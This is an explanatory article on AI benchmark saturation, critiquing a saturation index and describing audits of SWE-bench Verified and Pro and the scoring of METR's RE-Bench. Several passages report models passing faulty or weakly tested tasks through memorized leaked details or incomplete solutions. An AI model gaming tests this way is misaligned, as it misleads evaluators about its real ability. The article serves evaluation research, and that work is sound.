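# Benchmark saturation and research-engineering tests such as RE-Bench

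## What is a benchmark, and when is it saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a new model, and these scores influence investment, purchasing and regulation. Most benchmarks are useful for only a limited time. As scores rise, the best systems bunch together near the top of the scale, and comparing them on the same tasks reveals little about which is better. Researchers call this saturation. Saturation matters a good deal for tests of long, skilled work such as RE-Bench, a suite of machine-learning research engineering tasks, because forecasters and safety teams use the scores to judge how much AI systems could contribute to AI research.

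### The parts of a benchmark

HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, is a simple example with 164 Python problems, each called a task or item. An AI system writes a program for each problem, automatic tests check whether the program works, and the score is the share of problems solved. Other benchmarks give partial credit or compare an answer with a reference text, but every system still faces the same tasks and the same scoring rule.

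A model is the trained network, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a question-and-answer benchmark, the model may need only the question. Longer tasks require a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, so the score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the scaffold can contribute to a score. GAIA is a set of 466 assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 of them under three scaffolds: one that alternates between reasoning and acting in a simple loop, one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that writes a plan and then carries it out. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold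 than with the worst. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 4 to 6 points, depending on the difficulty level. The 28-point gap is a high-end estimate because it leaves out runs broken by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. Still, 14 points is far more than the usual gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, the public table of scores for a benchmark.

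A score of 80% is hard to interpret without a reference point. One is a human baseline, the measured result of skilled people on the same tasks under similar conditions. This result depends heavily on who the people were and what they had to work with, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had during the test.

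Another reference point is the ceiling, the highest score that any system can reach in practice, which may be below 100%. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that even the best conceivable model cannot score 100% if some items are mislabeled. The lowest meaningful score may also be above 0%, since random guessing earns 50% on a test with two equally common answers. Ott and colleagues add that careful estimates of these limits do not exist for the vast majority of benchmarks.

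### Three conditions under one name

Writers use "saturated" in at least three senses. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models match human performance within the margin of error. Ott and colleagues reserve the term for benchmarks on which systems have reached the inherent ceiling and cannot improve further. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, emphasize the loss of a benchmark's ability to distinguish between the top models.

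A benchmark can meet any of these conditions without the others. Suppose experts score 70% on a large test whose faulty items put the ceiling at 96%. If five models have scores spread from 74% to 90%, they all beat the experts, but the test can still rank them easily. If one of them then scores 96%, it has reached the ceiling, but the test still separates it from the others. If all five instead score 60%, the test cannot rank them, even though they are below both the experts and the ceiling.

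Akhtar and colleagues call the last of these cases stagnation, where the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. They call a benchmark saturated only if those scores are both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. Their definition leaves out the human baseline, partly because good baselines are scarce and partly because models can pass human level and still be easy to tell apart.

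A saturated benchmark has no room left for improvement, whereas scores on a stagnated one can rise again when a better kind of model appears. Such recoveries are fairly common, so a period of flat scores is weak evidence that a benchmark is saturated. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores in language processing and computer vision by shape, and found that 378 rose early and then flattened, while 241 stayed flat for a time and then rose sharply. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a technical breakthrough later ended.

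### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express saturation as a number between 0 and 1. They take the five highest scores on a benchmark's leaderboard, written as fractions from s₁ (the best) to s₅, and compare the gap between s₁ and s₅ with the gap that chance alone might produce.

Chance enters because any test is a sample. A model that solves 95% of the 400 problems on one test would score slightly differently on another 400 problems of the same kind. The standard error expresses the typical size of that variation. For items marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formula, in which n is the number of items:

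SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Akhtar and colleagues change only n, replacing it with an "effective" size equal to the square root of n. A test of 400 items counts as 20, and a test of 10,000 counts as 100. They do this because the benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest ones would have such small standard errors that almost any gap would look meaningful.

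The remaining steps are short. The standard error of the difference between the best and the fifth-best score is

SE(difference) = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

The ratio R expresses the observed gap in units of that error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(difference)

The saturation index S then follows as

S = exp(−R²)

If the five models have identical scores, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S reaches 0.7 and very high when it reaches 0.9.

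If the best model scores 95% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%, the two products s(1 − s) are 0.0475 and 0.0736, which sum to 0.1211. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points. The ratio of the 3-point gap to this error, R, is 0.39, so S is about 0.86, well inside the "high" band. With 10,000 items and the same scores, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, R rises to 0.86, and S drops to about 0.48, which counts as moderate.

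### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear rules, regular use and reasonably current leaderboards, then added some to fill gaps, for a final sample of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's top scores and properties such as age, size, language and answer format.

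Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9 or more. The paper's example entries list 2025 models such as o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5, so these counts describe the leaderboards of that period. Newer models will have changed some of the values.

The team then fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of each property while holding the others constant. Age and number of items were the most consistent predictors, with higher indices for older benchmarks and lower indices for larger ones. Comparing benchmarks by age alone showed a much weaker pattern. Among those released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the average index rose only from 0.51 to 0.60, a trend that was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise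 their models for any benchmark that doesn't change, but they acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation showed no detectable benefit. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, mostly because they were younger, averaging 33 months old against 49. Expert-written benchmarks appeared to saturate more slowly than others of comparable age, though these groups also differed in age.

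Akhtar and colleagues put most emphasis on their result for private test sets, whose questions the owner keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. They found no meaningful difference between private and public benchmarks, and the slides list the protective effect of secrecy among the myths that the study refutes. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support so firm a conclusion. If about half of all benchmarks saturate, there is about a one in sixteen chance that four chosen at random would all be unsaturated. On this simple calculation, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance even if none of the private benchmarks had saturated. The study therefore gives very little evidence that secrecy fails to protect benchmarks, although it gives none that secrecy works.

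### How well the index works

The finding about test size should also be given less weight. The number of items is part of the formula for S, so a regression of S on test size will partly reflect the formula. In the worked example, increasing the number of items from 400 to 10,000 cut S from 0.86 to 0.48 with no change in the scores. The advice to build larger tests is still sound because more items reduce sampling error, but this follows from elementary statistics and doesn't depend on the survey.

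A more serious difficulty is that Akhtar and colleagues define saturation by two conditions, but their index measures only whether the leading models' scores are bunched together, not whether they are near the ceiling. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling by assumption, whether it scores 99% or 40%. For example, LiveBench, whose questions are regularly renewed, has an index of 0.99, higher than that of Math-500, although its leading models scored only about 79% and those on Math-500 were nearly perfect. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe the LiveBench case as stagnation. The 29 of 60 benchmarks counted as saturated are therefore benchmarks with bunched leaders, and some unknown number of them are stagnated benchmarks on which later models could score well above the current leaders.

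The formula gives a slightly higher index to a gap in the middle of the scale than to the same gap near the top, when it should do the reverse. This happens because the product s(1 − s) is largest at 50%. With 400 items, scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.86, while scores of 51.5% and 48.5% give 0.96.

The formula for R also uses the square root of the number of items, which has no basis in sampling theory and changes the results considerably. The table below lists the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as case studies. The last column shows R recalculated from their figures with the full number of items instead of its square root. Their rule of thumb is that two scores are statistically alike when R is 1.96 or less.

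| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R | S | R with full item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench (mixed, renewed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

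On Math-500 and LiveBench, the top models are indistinguishable by both methods. The methods disagree on LiveCodeBench, where the index shows high saturation but the textbook error would separate the best model from the fifth. The paper's descriptions do not quite fit the square-root version either. Akhtar and colleagues write that the spread on TruthfulQA exceeds the uncertainty, but the spread is 6.7 points and their own standard error is 8.6. They credit Humanity's Last Exam with strong discriminating power at an R of 1.23, but under the 1.96 rule its top five models would be indistinguishable. Applied strictly, that rule would make the top models indistinguishable on every benchmark with an index above about 0.02.

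Their sensitivity check supports this. When they replaced the square root with the full item count, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only 18% stayed in the same band, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, unlike the headline count. A larger effective size always lowers the index, so using the full item count could only reduce the number of benchmarks above 0.7.

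Even the textbook formula understates what a test can resolve when two models answer the same questions. Models tend to find the same items hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out if one compares them item by item. Miller therefore recommends paired comparison, with the standard error

SE(paired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation )

where SE₁ and SE₂ belong to the two models and the correlation describes how closely their item scores move together. In the example with 400 items, the unpaired textbook error is 1.7 points, and the 3-point gap amounts to 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired error is 1.2 points and the gap grows to 2.4 standard errors. Two models that the index places in a highly saturated group would then be distinguishable after all. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the potential gain concrete.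 A model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems has an unpaired standard error of about 4 points, and controlled experiments that pair the models and average over repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller. The catch is that pairing needs the result on every item for both models, and a leaderboard of total scores does not contain it.

There is still some reason to use a large standard error. Items are often related, as when several questions refer to one passage, and related items carry less information than independent ones. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which is equivalent to having roughly 1,000 independent questions. Taking the square root of the number of questions would give only 98, so clustering justifies some reduction in the effective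 number of questions, but a much smaller one.

Different teams test their models with different prompts and scaffolds, which adds error to leaderboards that the number of items does not account for. Akhtar and colleagues list inconsistent set-ups among the limits of their data, and the gap of 14 to 28 points that Starace found for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA tasks is larger than any in the table's third column. For scores from mixed sources, an error of 8 points may be more accurate than one of 1.7. However, nobody has shown that the square root of n is the right allowance for these differences, and it is probably too large where one team has tested all the models in the same way. The index is best used to find benchmarks that deserve a closer look, and a paired test can then show whether a particular benchmark still separates two particular models.

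### Saturation as success

Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it claims to measure, scores that converge near the ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task. The sensible response is then to call the task solved and move on. Convergence is a problem when the test is too small, too narrow or too noisy to detect differences between models that remain in their robustness or their performance on new material. In that case the benchmark needs revision or expansion.

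Telling these situations apart requires evidence from outside the leaderboard. When the problems behind Math-500 first appeared in March 2021, the best result in the accompanying paper was 6.9%, from GPT-2. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on Math-500, as expected for a solved task. But the same data list contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, among the benchmark's known faults, and readers cannot tell from the scores how much of the 99% comes from mathematical skill and how much from memory.

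## Why do benchmarks fill up so quickly?

Benchmarks fill up quickly partly because models have improved quickly, and partly because of how people choose, grade and publish tasks. Faulty items also lower the highest achievable score, so models reach it sooner.

### Three lifetimes

GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics whose answers are hard to find by searching the web. On its 198-question Diamond version, specialists score about 65% in their own field and experts from other fields score 34%, according to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark scores. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research institute Epoch AI, said on its podcast that GPQA came out at the end of 2023 and was saturated about two years later. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for its flagship model, all six models compared scored between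 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. With only 198 questions, the best of them can't be distinguished from the fifth-best, even using the textbook standard error.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, was released in early 2025 and is not yet saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a best score of 13.4% at release and 44.7% in April 2026. These appear to be scores without tools, since AI Stats, a tracker of mostly self-reported results, lists 58.7% with tools a month earlier. It also lists 64.7% with tools in April 2026, and the best score in OpenAI's September table is 65.0%. The small change over those five months could mean that progress has stalled or that the highest achievable score is not much above 65%, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

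FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, filled fastest. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Epoch later measured 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

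The first and last of these scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch changed the problems in between. In January 2026, it addressed faults in two of them, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Of the remaining 43, 2 are public and 41 count towards the score, so a score of 97.6% means 40 solved problems.

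Faults in the old problem set could have lowered scores considerably. If models could not get credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score was about 60%, or 29 of the 48 problems then scored. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, which is 18 problems, would have been 62% of that maximum. This is the extreme case, since some faults may not have affected the expected answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, confirms that the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Some of the jump from 38% to 97.6% therefore comes from the repairs. The starting score of 5% would change little, to about 8% of the maximum.

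Tier 4 is not yet saturated by the definition of Akhtar and colleagues, because it can still rank models weaker than Astra. In the same table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% and Claude Opus 5 73.2%. OpenAI nevertheless describes Tier 4 as saturated, and Astra does have almost no room left to improve on it.

### Better models, and tasks just beyond them

FrontierMath also offers some evidence that the gains in ability are real. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems scored in the old Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20. If leaked answers explained the scores, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those and 50% of the other 20, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. Epoch found no statistically significant difference for GPT-5.4 Pro, and the 20 problems may be easier, so a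 small leak remains possible, but these figures make a large one unlikely. Epoch also reports in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that several models solved a mathematics problem that had been open until then, so they could not have memorized a published answer.

Benchmarks fill up quickly partly because designers choose tasks that current models only just fail, so a model can score near zero and still be close to success. If the tasks are of similar difficulty, a model that can solve a few of them is close to solving most, and the benchmark fills soon after scores start to rise. A benchmark's useful life depends more on the range of difficulty its tasks cover than on a low starting score. Building a test also takes months, during which models keep improving. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch, says that many early tasks for MirrorCode, a programming benchmark he meant to be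 very hard, were saturated before its release.

### Automatic scoring and training for the test

Adamczewski observes that basically all traditional benchmarks use an algorithm to check whether an answer is correct. This makes testing cheap and consistent, but developers can also use the same kind of check to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Developers can repeat this on an enormous scale if a program does the scoring, but not if a person has to read every answer, so the tasks that are easiest to grade are also the easiest to train on.

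Burnham points out that AI companies buy collections of practice tasks, known as training environments, and that one of these may happen to resemble a secret benchmark. Scores on that benchmark could then rise quickly without any leak.

Benchmarks graded by people can also fill up quickly. People grade the answers in GDPVal, OpenAI's test of office tasks, and Burnham considers it close to saturated. People also grade the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance jobs, but he says models are not even close to saturating it. The type of work probably matters more here than who grades it. GDPVal supplies the necessary documents and usually asks for a document in return, while most of the freelance jobs call for multimedia work.

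Developers also try to raise their scores on particular benchmarks. An Epoch AI review of a forecasting survey notes that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, first when it announces a model, and that some people are employed to raise scores on it. Some of the survey's respondents expected rapid progress for this reason. The median forecast for the score at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual result was 80.9%. The effect of this attention on scores is hard to isolate. Burnham says models have made only halting progress on Epoch's chess puzzles, which developers presumably care less about. That fits the idea that attention speeds saturation, though chess puzzles may also be unusually hard for these models.

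### Leaked answers

A model's training data may also include the test material. One way to check is to test the model on similar tasks that are too recent to be in that data. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original set but 39.0% on a version built from vulnerabilities from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

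We would expect these drops if exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the original scores. But the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain all of Astra's 61-point drop. Even so, the drop shows that a perfect score on old material can be a poor guide to performance on new material of the same kind.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. SWE-bench Verified had both errors of this kind and leaked answers.

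Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that resolves the problem. Hidden tests then check that the change works and that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to filter out unfair ones.

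Progress had slowed by early 2026, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

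The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required a particular implementation. In a task from the project pylint, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not request. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

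The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests are one of the main causes of such failures, so faulty tasks should be much more common among these 138 than among the other 362. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which means that at least 16.4% of the full 500 are faulty. The unaudited tasks may include more. Their tests must accept at least some solutions, since o3 solved these tasks consistently, but some could be too lenient and accept incomplete ones.

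Epoch AI's own estimate is lower. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. In its review of the forecasting survey, Epoch adds that at least one model had at some point solved 87% of the tasks. If 16.4% of tasks were truly impossible, that figure could not be much above 84%. Either OpenAI's reviewers were too strict about some tasks, or models had passed some of them using information missing from the issue.

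OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. This information is in Django's public release notes.

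OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by having GPT-5 prompt three models from different developers. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and varied its approach to draw out memorized details. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix when given only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorized, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown.

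The two problems make each other worse. Once a model has solved most of the fair tasks, it can still gain points by knowing the hidden details that unfair tests require. Higher scores at this stage may reflect better memory more than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

Changes in the test set-up also make scores harder to compare over time. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits (the amount of text a model may process) in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. An earlier Epoch AI review of the benchmark concluded that the scaffold affects scores as much as the model does.

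### SWE-bench Pro had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, and it withdrew its recommendation.

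Unlike the 59.4% from February, these percentages describe the whole public set. They still do not put the ceiling at 70%, because models can pass some broken tasks. Some tests were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, which raises scores. Agents found this fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4%. Roughly 23% to 25% of tasks had other faults, mainly overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions. If all of those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%. The best score is slightly higher, at 80.3%, so models must have passed some of them anyway. They may have inferred what was required from nearby code, guessed correctly or relied on memory. In February, OpenAI had found some leakage from SWE-bench Pro, though much less than from SWE-bench Verified.

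### Burnham's case for optimism

Burnham thinks people are too pessimistic about fast saturation. He argues that it comes in bursts, when a new kind of model appears. Around the time of GPT-4, models saturated many of the simpler language and question-answering tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, later saturated several mathematics tests, and coding agents have recently done the same to programming tasks. Burnham estimates that such jumps occur about every 18 months. A carefully designed test can survive one. GPQA scores rose sharply in late 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the test took about another year to saturate.

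He also argues that a benchmark can be worth having even if models saturate it on the day of its release. Its designers chose the tasks months earlier because they expected them to be hard, so a full score is definite evidence of progress that was previously only a vague impression. To avoid wasting months of work, he suggests first releasing a few of the hardest tasks to see whether models can solve them. He thinks any useful task that a model still fails after half a day of serious attempts could be the start of a new benchmark.

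A full score is informative about what models can do if the tasks are sound and the answers have not leaked. But it sets only a lower limit on their ability, so it cannot show how much the next model has improved. Adamczewski shares much of Burnham's optimism but says that we would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated.

Burnham made his case before GPT-6 Astra filled Tier 4, which lasted only 14 months even though professional mathematicians had worked on it. Harder problems were still available. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3%, or two of the 68.

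## How is a research-engineering test suite built and scored?

RE-Bench's tasks have no correct answer at which progress stops, so the suite avoids one cause of rapid saturation. Each task is to improve something, such as a program's speed or a model's accuracy, and a better result earns a higher score. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published the suite in 2024. According to METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), the suite was designed to measure how well AI agents could automate a day of machine-learning engineering. An agent here is a model whose scaffold lets it run commands and work through a task in many steps.

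### The seven tasks

RE-Bench has seven tasks, each of which should take a human expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists the tasks and their scoring rules.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the time needed to fine-tune on 1,000 examples |
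| Optimize a Kernel | Write a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip (GPU), that computes running totals of a function | Logarithm of the time needed for 10¹¹ random inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | log(loss − 1.5) on web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best balance between model width and training steps for a larger run | Loss with the chosen settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
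| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that predicts text without standard operations such as division and exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn the small version of GPT-2 into a useful chatbot | Average win rate against two other versions of GPT-2, with the model Llama-3 8B as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve competition problems in the programming language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

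Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, as it is for running time.

In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which predicts when AI will match the best programmers at AI companies, Lifland and Jurkovic consider the tasks highly relevant to AI research. For instance, engineers at these companies often write training scripts and speed up code. METR also considers writing fast kernels a bottleneck in AI development, and later built a separate test for it.

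### What agents and people have to work with

The agent receives written instructions, some starting material and access to a virtual machine with GPUs. Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a simple scaffold called Modular. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a usage limit. In most tasks, the agent can also run the scoring function on its current solution at any time. The exception is the Scaling Law Experiment, which hides the score, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains.

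The human baseline comes from paid professionals. METR gave them eight hours per task and told them to score as high as they could. They could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be too high. The baseline measures how people performed with access to AI tools from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from it how well they would have done alone.

### How raw results become one score

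Seconds, losses and win rates have no meaningful average. RE-Bench therefore puts every result on a human-normalised scale, where 1 is the result of a reference solution written by a human expert. If the starting material counts as 0, the normalised score is

(start − result) / (start − reference)

with all three values in the task's raw units.

The choice of raw unit can change the score considerably. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that on the Optimize LLM Foundry task, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode cut the script's running time from 300 to 47 seconds, while the human reference solution took 94 seconds. This result can be scored in at least three ways.

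| Scale | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | (300 − 47) / (300 − 94) | 1.23 |
| Logarithm of seconds | ln(300 / 47) / ln(300 / 94) | 1.60 |
| Ratio of speeds | 94 / 47 | 2.0 |

RE-Bench scores this task on the logarithm of running time, so the result scores 1.60. Google DeepMind describes it as double the human-normalised baseline score. The speed is double the baseline, but a score of 2.0 under METR's rule would have required a running time of about 29 seconds. The description may be loose wording, but if Google DeepMind did count the result as 2.0, its average over five tasks would be 0.08 too high.

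One advantage of the logarithm is that halving the running time in this task is always worth 0.60 points, however fast the script already is. On a scale of plain seconds, going from 300 to 150 seconds would earn 0.73 points, but going from 94 to 47 would earn only 0.23. Even a script that took no time at all would score just 1.46, which would leave little room to reward very fast scripts. Scoring by the ratio of speeds has a different fault, because the untouched script would already get 0.31.

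The formula log(loss − 1.5) works similarly, with 1.5 as an assumed floor. Reducing the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 earns the same credit as reducing it from 2.5 to 2.0, because each halves the distance to the floor.

A score of 1 equals the result of one expert solution, so its difficulty depends on how good that solution was. Lifland and Jurkovic cite estimates from the original RE-Bench paper of the highest possible score on each task. The midpoints of these estimates range from about 1.2 to 2.3 and average 1.67. An agent that scores 1.2 may therefore be near the maximum on one task and at only about half the maximum on another. Two of the seven tasks account for about 40% of the available points, so they can strongly affect the average.

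Kwa and colleagues scored each run as a success or failure so that they could combine RE-Bench with other tests. A run counted as a success if it reached the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, an online table, presents METR's results for 37 systems in this form. The conversion discards much of the information in the open-ended scale, since an agent that barely reaches the threshold and one that doubles it both count as successes. It also caps the suite's score at 100%, which systems can reach while their normalised scores could still rise.

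### What people scored

The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. The 90th percentile was about 1.22. A typical expert thus fell well short of the reference solution after a full working day. "Human level" on RE-Bench could mean 0.66, the median participant's score, or 1, the reference solution's score.

People's median score rose by 0.06 points an hour during the first two hours and by 0.09 an hour during the next six. They probably spent much of the early time reading the code and planning. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings from METR's wider collection of tasks and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. Models usually know the common tools already, so a comparison after two hours probably favours them more than one after eight.

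### When is it fair to pick the best attempt?

Evaluators often let an agent attempt a task several times and keep the best result. This is best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts (p = 0.1), its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Best-of-16 scoring can therefore make an agent that usually fails look fairly dependable.

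Best-of-k can also make a test saturate sooner. An agent that succeeds in 20% of single attempts reaches 97% with 16 attempts, and one that succeeds in 40% reaches almost 100%. The second agent is twice as reliable, but their best-of-16 results differ by only about 3 percentage points. RE-Bench's continuous scores reduce this effect, because the best attempts of two agents can still differ in quality.

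Scoring an agent on the best of several attempts (best-of-k) is fair if the agent could have picked that attempt itself. In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, it can time all its scripts and submit the fastest, as an engineer would. Lifland and Jurkovic use rules from a forecasting survey that accept best-of-k on RE-Bench because the human participants could also see measures such as loss and running time. Under the same rules, the AI system may not use more computing power than a person's wages for the same task would buy.

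The Scaling Law Experiment is different because the agent has to choose its settings without seeing the score. If an evaluator graded 16 answers and kept the best, they would be using information the agent never had, and a lucky guess could pass for a good method. Lifland and Jurkovic leave this task out because models can too easily succeed at it by luck.

A noisy visible score can also mislead. Suppose 16 solutions are equally good and their measured scores differ only through random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be almost 1.8 standard deviations above the true value. Measuring the chosen solution again removes this bias.

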